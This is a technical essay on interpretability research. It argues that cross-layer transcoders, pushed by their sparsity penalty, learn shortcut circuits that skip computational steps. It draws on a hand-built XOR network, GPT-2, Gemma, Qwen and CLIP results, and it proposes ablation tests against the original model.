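Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged this risk in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers. On the capital-city prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the CLT's attribution graph and 3.7 in the graph from per-layer transcoders. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other. The CLT graph is easier to read but doesn't show this interaction. If the interaction also happens in the language model, the CLT graph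 is wrong about the mechanism.

### A two-step circuit reduced to one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, tests a CLT on a network whose mechanism is known. The researchers set the weights by hand so that the network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP blocks with residual connections and no attention. The first block computes

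$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

and the second combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1, so i is 1. If c and d were equal, only e would be 1, and i would be 0.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced the outputs of both blocks perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and the other four detected that one of the XORs was false.

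A simplified feature that computes a − b + c − d, with a JumpReLU threshold of 3, shows how this is possible. The sum is 4 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and at most 2 for the other fifteen inputs, so the feature is active only for this input. One decoder multiplies the activation by ¼ and writes the result to e and g, and a second decoder does the same for i. The prediction for i is correct, but it does not depend on e or g.

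Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the network perfectly. Their second-layer features responded only to e, f, g and h, as the real second block does.

The network computes i only if the second block's neuron is present and receives the first block's output. Yet projection scores would give source layer 1 all the credit for the second block's output. An ablation inside the CLT would seem to confirm this, because removing source layer 1's term destroys the output and keeping only that term preserves it.

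### Why extra decoders cost so little

The JumpReLU penalty depends on the norm of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature has N decoder vectors of norm 1, the concatenated vector has norm √N, so writing to four layers instead of one only doubles the norm. The tanh function then reduces the increase further. The table shows the penalty for writing a vector of norm 1 to each of four layers, with an activation of 1 and c = 1.

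| Features and penalty | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Four features with one decoder each | 4 × tanh(1) | 3.05 |
| One feature, decoders joined end to end | tanh(2) | 0.96 |
| One feature, decoder lengths added inside tanh | tanh(4) | 1.00 |
| One feature, separate tanh for each decoder | 4 × tanh(1) | 3.05 |

One feature that writes to four layers therefore incurs less than a third of the sparsity penalty of four features that write to one layer each. Under a top-k rule, a feature counts once towards k however many layers it writes to, so extra decoders carry no penalty.

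The researchers think the most promising remedy is to add up the decoder lengths instead of joining the vectors, so that N decoders would count N times rather than √N times. They had not tried this, but a commenter who tried it on Qwen 3 language models found little change in how active features were spread over the layers. The commenter also had trouble calibrating the coefficient inside the tanh, so the sum was probably inside it too. If so, the change may have been small because the penalty rises only from 0.96 to 1.00, as in the third row. Using a separate tanh for each decoder would remove the discount.

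The researchers also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers, such as the next five. This would prevent long shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but it would also split features that persist through the whole network. They also propose penalising uneven numbers of active features across layers, which could force a CLT to create spurious features for a layer that does very little. A third proposal is to reward features that track the activity of the model's neurons.

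### Does a different route matter?

In online comments on the work, one reader asked for inputs on which the CLT and the network give different outputs, such as values other than +1 and −1. For this reader, unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The simplified feature above fails this test. For (1, −1, 0.5, −1), the network's i is 0.5, but the feature predicts 0.875. A per-layer feature that sums e, f, g and h, has a threshold of 1 and writes half its activation would also be wrong, predicting 0.75, even though it reads the right variables. Errors on unfamiliar inputs therefore don't show by themselves that a transcoder has skipped a step.

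The researchers replied that two methods can also give the same answer on every input but compute it differently, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. The researchers therefore regard faithfulness as a stronger requirement than correct predictions.

Another commenter pointed out that a single MLP layer can compute the whole function, and asked whether the missing step matters. The reply was that a CLT is supposed to show how the model solved the task, and this model used two steps. That seems right for attribution. The lookup table would be good enough if the only purpose were to replace the network, but someone who used it to decide which layer to ablate would choose the wrong one.

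### Early credit in language models

The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small with matching settings. In the CLTs, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. One would expect this difference if early CLT features perform computation that later features would otherwise perform.

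For Gemma-2-2B, they used existing transcoders and added up the contributions in attribution graphs for several dozen prompts. Nearly all the contributions came from features in the first two layers with the CLT, but they were spread about evenly over depth with per-layer transcoders. This comparison is less well controlled than the one in GPT-2 because different groups had trained the two kinds of transcoder.

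In one case in Gemma, the CLT seems to have missed a specific step. The text of the MIT software licence contains a list of verbs that ends in "sell". Per-layer transcoders found features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and changing their strength made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell". The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT's graph, and that graph suggested that Gemma had memorised the licence.

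A commenter objected that this shows only that the CLT missed one feature in one case. The researchers answered that the loss function makes such omissions systematic and that they were working on more cases. They also concede that the CLT's account of Gemma could be correct, since Gemma's actual mechanism is unknown.

Early layers don't dominate every CLT. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B and let it distribute 360 active features per token freely across the layers. Most layers from 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 features, and the last layer received fewer than one. The middle layers are also the hardest to reconstruct, so much of this distribution matches reconstruction difficulty. But layer 3 received 13.8 features despite being easy to reconstruct, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to cheap decoders. The feature count of a JumpReLU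 CLT peaked in the same middle layer. The GPT-2 result may therefore be an extreme case of a bias that is weaker in other models.

Good overall scores don't rule out the bias. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs generally beat per-layer transcoders on the replacement score, even with equal numbers of parameters. This score is the share of influence from input to output that passes only through features, not error terms, so a shortcut through features counts in full. They also describe a CLT analysis of how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Its results differed somewhat from the circuit that earlier researchers had found, and some of its features responded only to a narrow range of years.

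### The class token in CLIP

In the heatmaps by Chatzoudis and colleagues, several early layers get as much credit as the last layer for the class token's last MLP output. Information from the early layers may really accumulate in the residual stream and stay there until the last MLP block reads it. Or the middle layers may transform that information first, and the CLT may take a shortcut past those steps. The early layers may also supply only the part of the output that is the same for every image.

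The heatmaps provide some evidence against a large shortcut. The CLT uses the same decoders for patch tokens, where most of the credit stays with each layer's own features. A patch token contains its own part of the image from the start, so shortcuts should be easier there than in the class token.

The transcoder also has less information to form a shortcut from at the class token than in the toy network, where the first layer has access to all four inputs. Early class-token features can predict the effect of content that attention brings in later only if they already respond to something correlated with it. The early credit therefore more likely comes from the constant part of the output. The class token's first-layer vectors are probably very similar for all images, much like Olah's repeated vector, for which the transcoder learned a separate feature.

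The removal test by Chatzoudis and colleagues probably used ReLU-Top-k, a sparsity rule that allows up to 128 active features in every layer. This rule doesn't reward leaving late features inactive, so the pressure on a CLT to shift work to earlier layers is weaker than under JumpReLU. But early features can still reduce the error in the last MLP output without a penalty. The warning sign in GPT-2, an excess of active features in early layers, can't appear when every layer has the same limit. It would be worth checking for in the JumpReLU versions, which the researchers also trained.

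### Why removing terms can't decide between them

Suppose a feature at source layer 1 and another at source layer 12 always have the same activation. Two CLTs use them to predict the same vector, (4, 0), but differ in how much each feature contributes.

| | Term of layer 1 | Term of layer 12 | Top term removed | Only top term kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First CLT | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
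| Second CLT | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |

The projection scores are 0.75 and 0.25 in the first CLT and 0.25 and 0.75 in the second. Both CLTs have the same reconstruction error and the same removal test results. The removal test would therefore support the claim that layer 1 dominates just as well as the claim that layer 12 does. The original model is the same in both rows, so only a test that involves the original model can show which division is right.

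### Tests against the original model

One such test ablates the original source layer. In the toy network, setting e, f, g and h to zero after the first block makes i zero too. The CLT's first-layer features read only a, b, c and d, so unless a second-layer feature becomes active, its prediction for i stays the same, and the mismatch shows that the CLT skipped the step through e, f, g and h.

For CLIP, the ablation has to distinguish direct from indirect influence. One run could replace a layer's contribution with its dataset mean only in the input to the last MLP block, leaving the middle layers unchanged. If the early credit reflects accumulation, this should change the last MLP output in ways that the CLT's terms predict. A second run could replace the contribution at its source and let the middle layers recompute. A large change only in the second run would mean that the information reaches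 the last block through intermediate steps. Because a CLT encoder reads everything the token has accumulated so far, the ablations should cover the accumulated sum at each depth as well as the output of single layers.

In a related test, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to their language model and to the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The class-token claim depends on links that span up to eleven layers, where these discrepancies would matter most. Chatzoudis and colleagues report no such comparison for CLIP.

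Chatzoudis and colleagues trained a set of per-layer transcoders on ViT-B/32 with the same k, so a comparison could start from those. The table shows accuracy when either the cross-layer or the per-layer transcoders replace the class token's last two MLP outputs.

| Dataset | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.29% | 61.39% |
| COCO | 43.00% | 43.10% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.84% | 80.72% |

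Per-layer transcoders build the last MLP output entirely from last-layer features and preserve accuracy about as well as the CLT does. So preserving CLIP's accuracy doesn't require crediting early layers directly. Accuracy is a weak test here, though, because the class token's MLP outputs may matter little. The next step would be to trace the inputs of the last-layer features back through the earlier layers. If those inputs came mostly from what early layers had written, accumulation would be the better explanation.

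Ding and colleagues traced circuits through per-layer transcoders in this way, using icons that stand for abstract concepts. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, credit for the predicted concept peaked in the first two layers and again in the fifth and sixth. DINOv2 showed broadly the same trend. Early credit in a vision transformer can thus arise without cross-layer decoders. But the measure follows credit from the class score back through the whole network, counting it again at each earlier depth, and it uses activations averaged over patches. It doesn't show which layers the last MLP block draws on in the class token.

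Retraining the JumpReLU CLTs with a separate tanh for each decoder would test the effect of letting features add decoders with little extra penalty. If early layers then received less credit while reconstruction stayed equally good, the original penalty probably produced the credit they lost. The top-k versions have no penalty to change, so one would have to limit how many layers ahead their features can write, or add a penalty for each decoder.

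A planted circuit would give the clearest answer. One could add a few coordinates to CLIP's residual stream and set weights by hand so that two MLP blocks, several layers apart, compute the XOR function on the class token. A CLT trained on the modified model should credit the second block for the final step. If it credited only the first, that would show the shortcut can occur in a vision transformer of realistic size, with natural activations in all the other coordinates. Correctly crediting the second block would be less conclusive, because a CLT could recover a simple planted circuit and still skip steps in the circuits CLIP learned.
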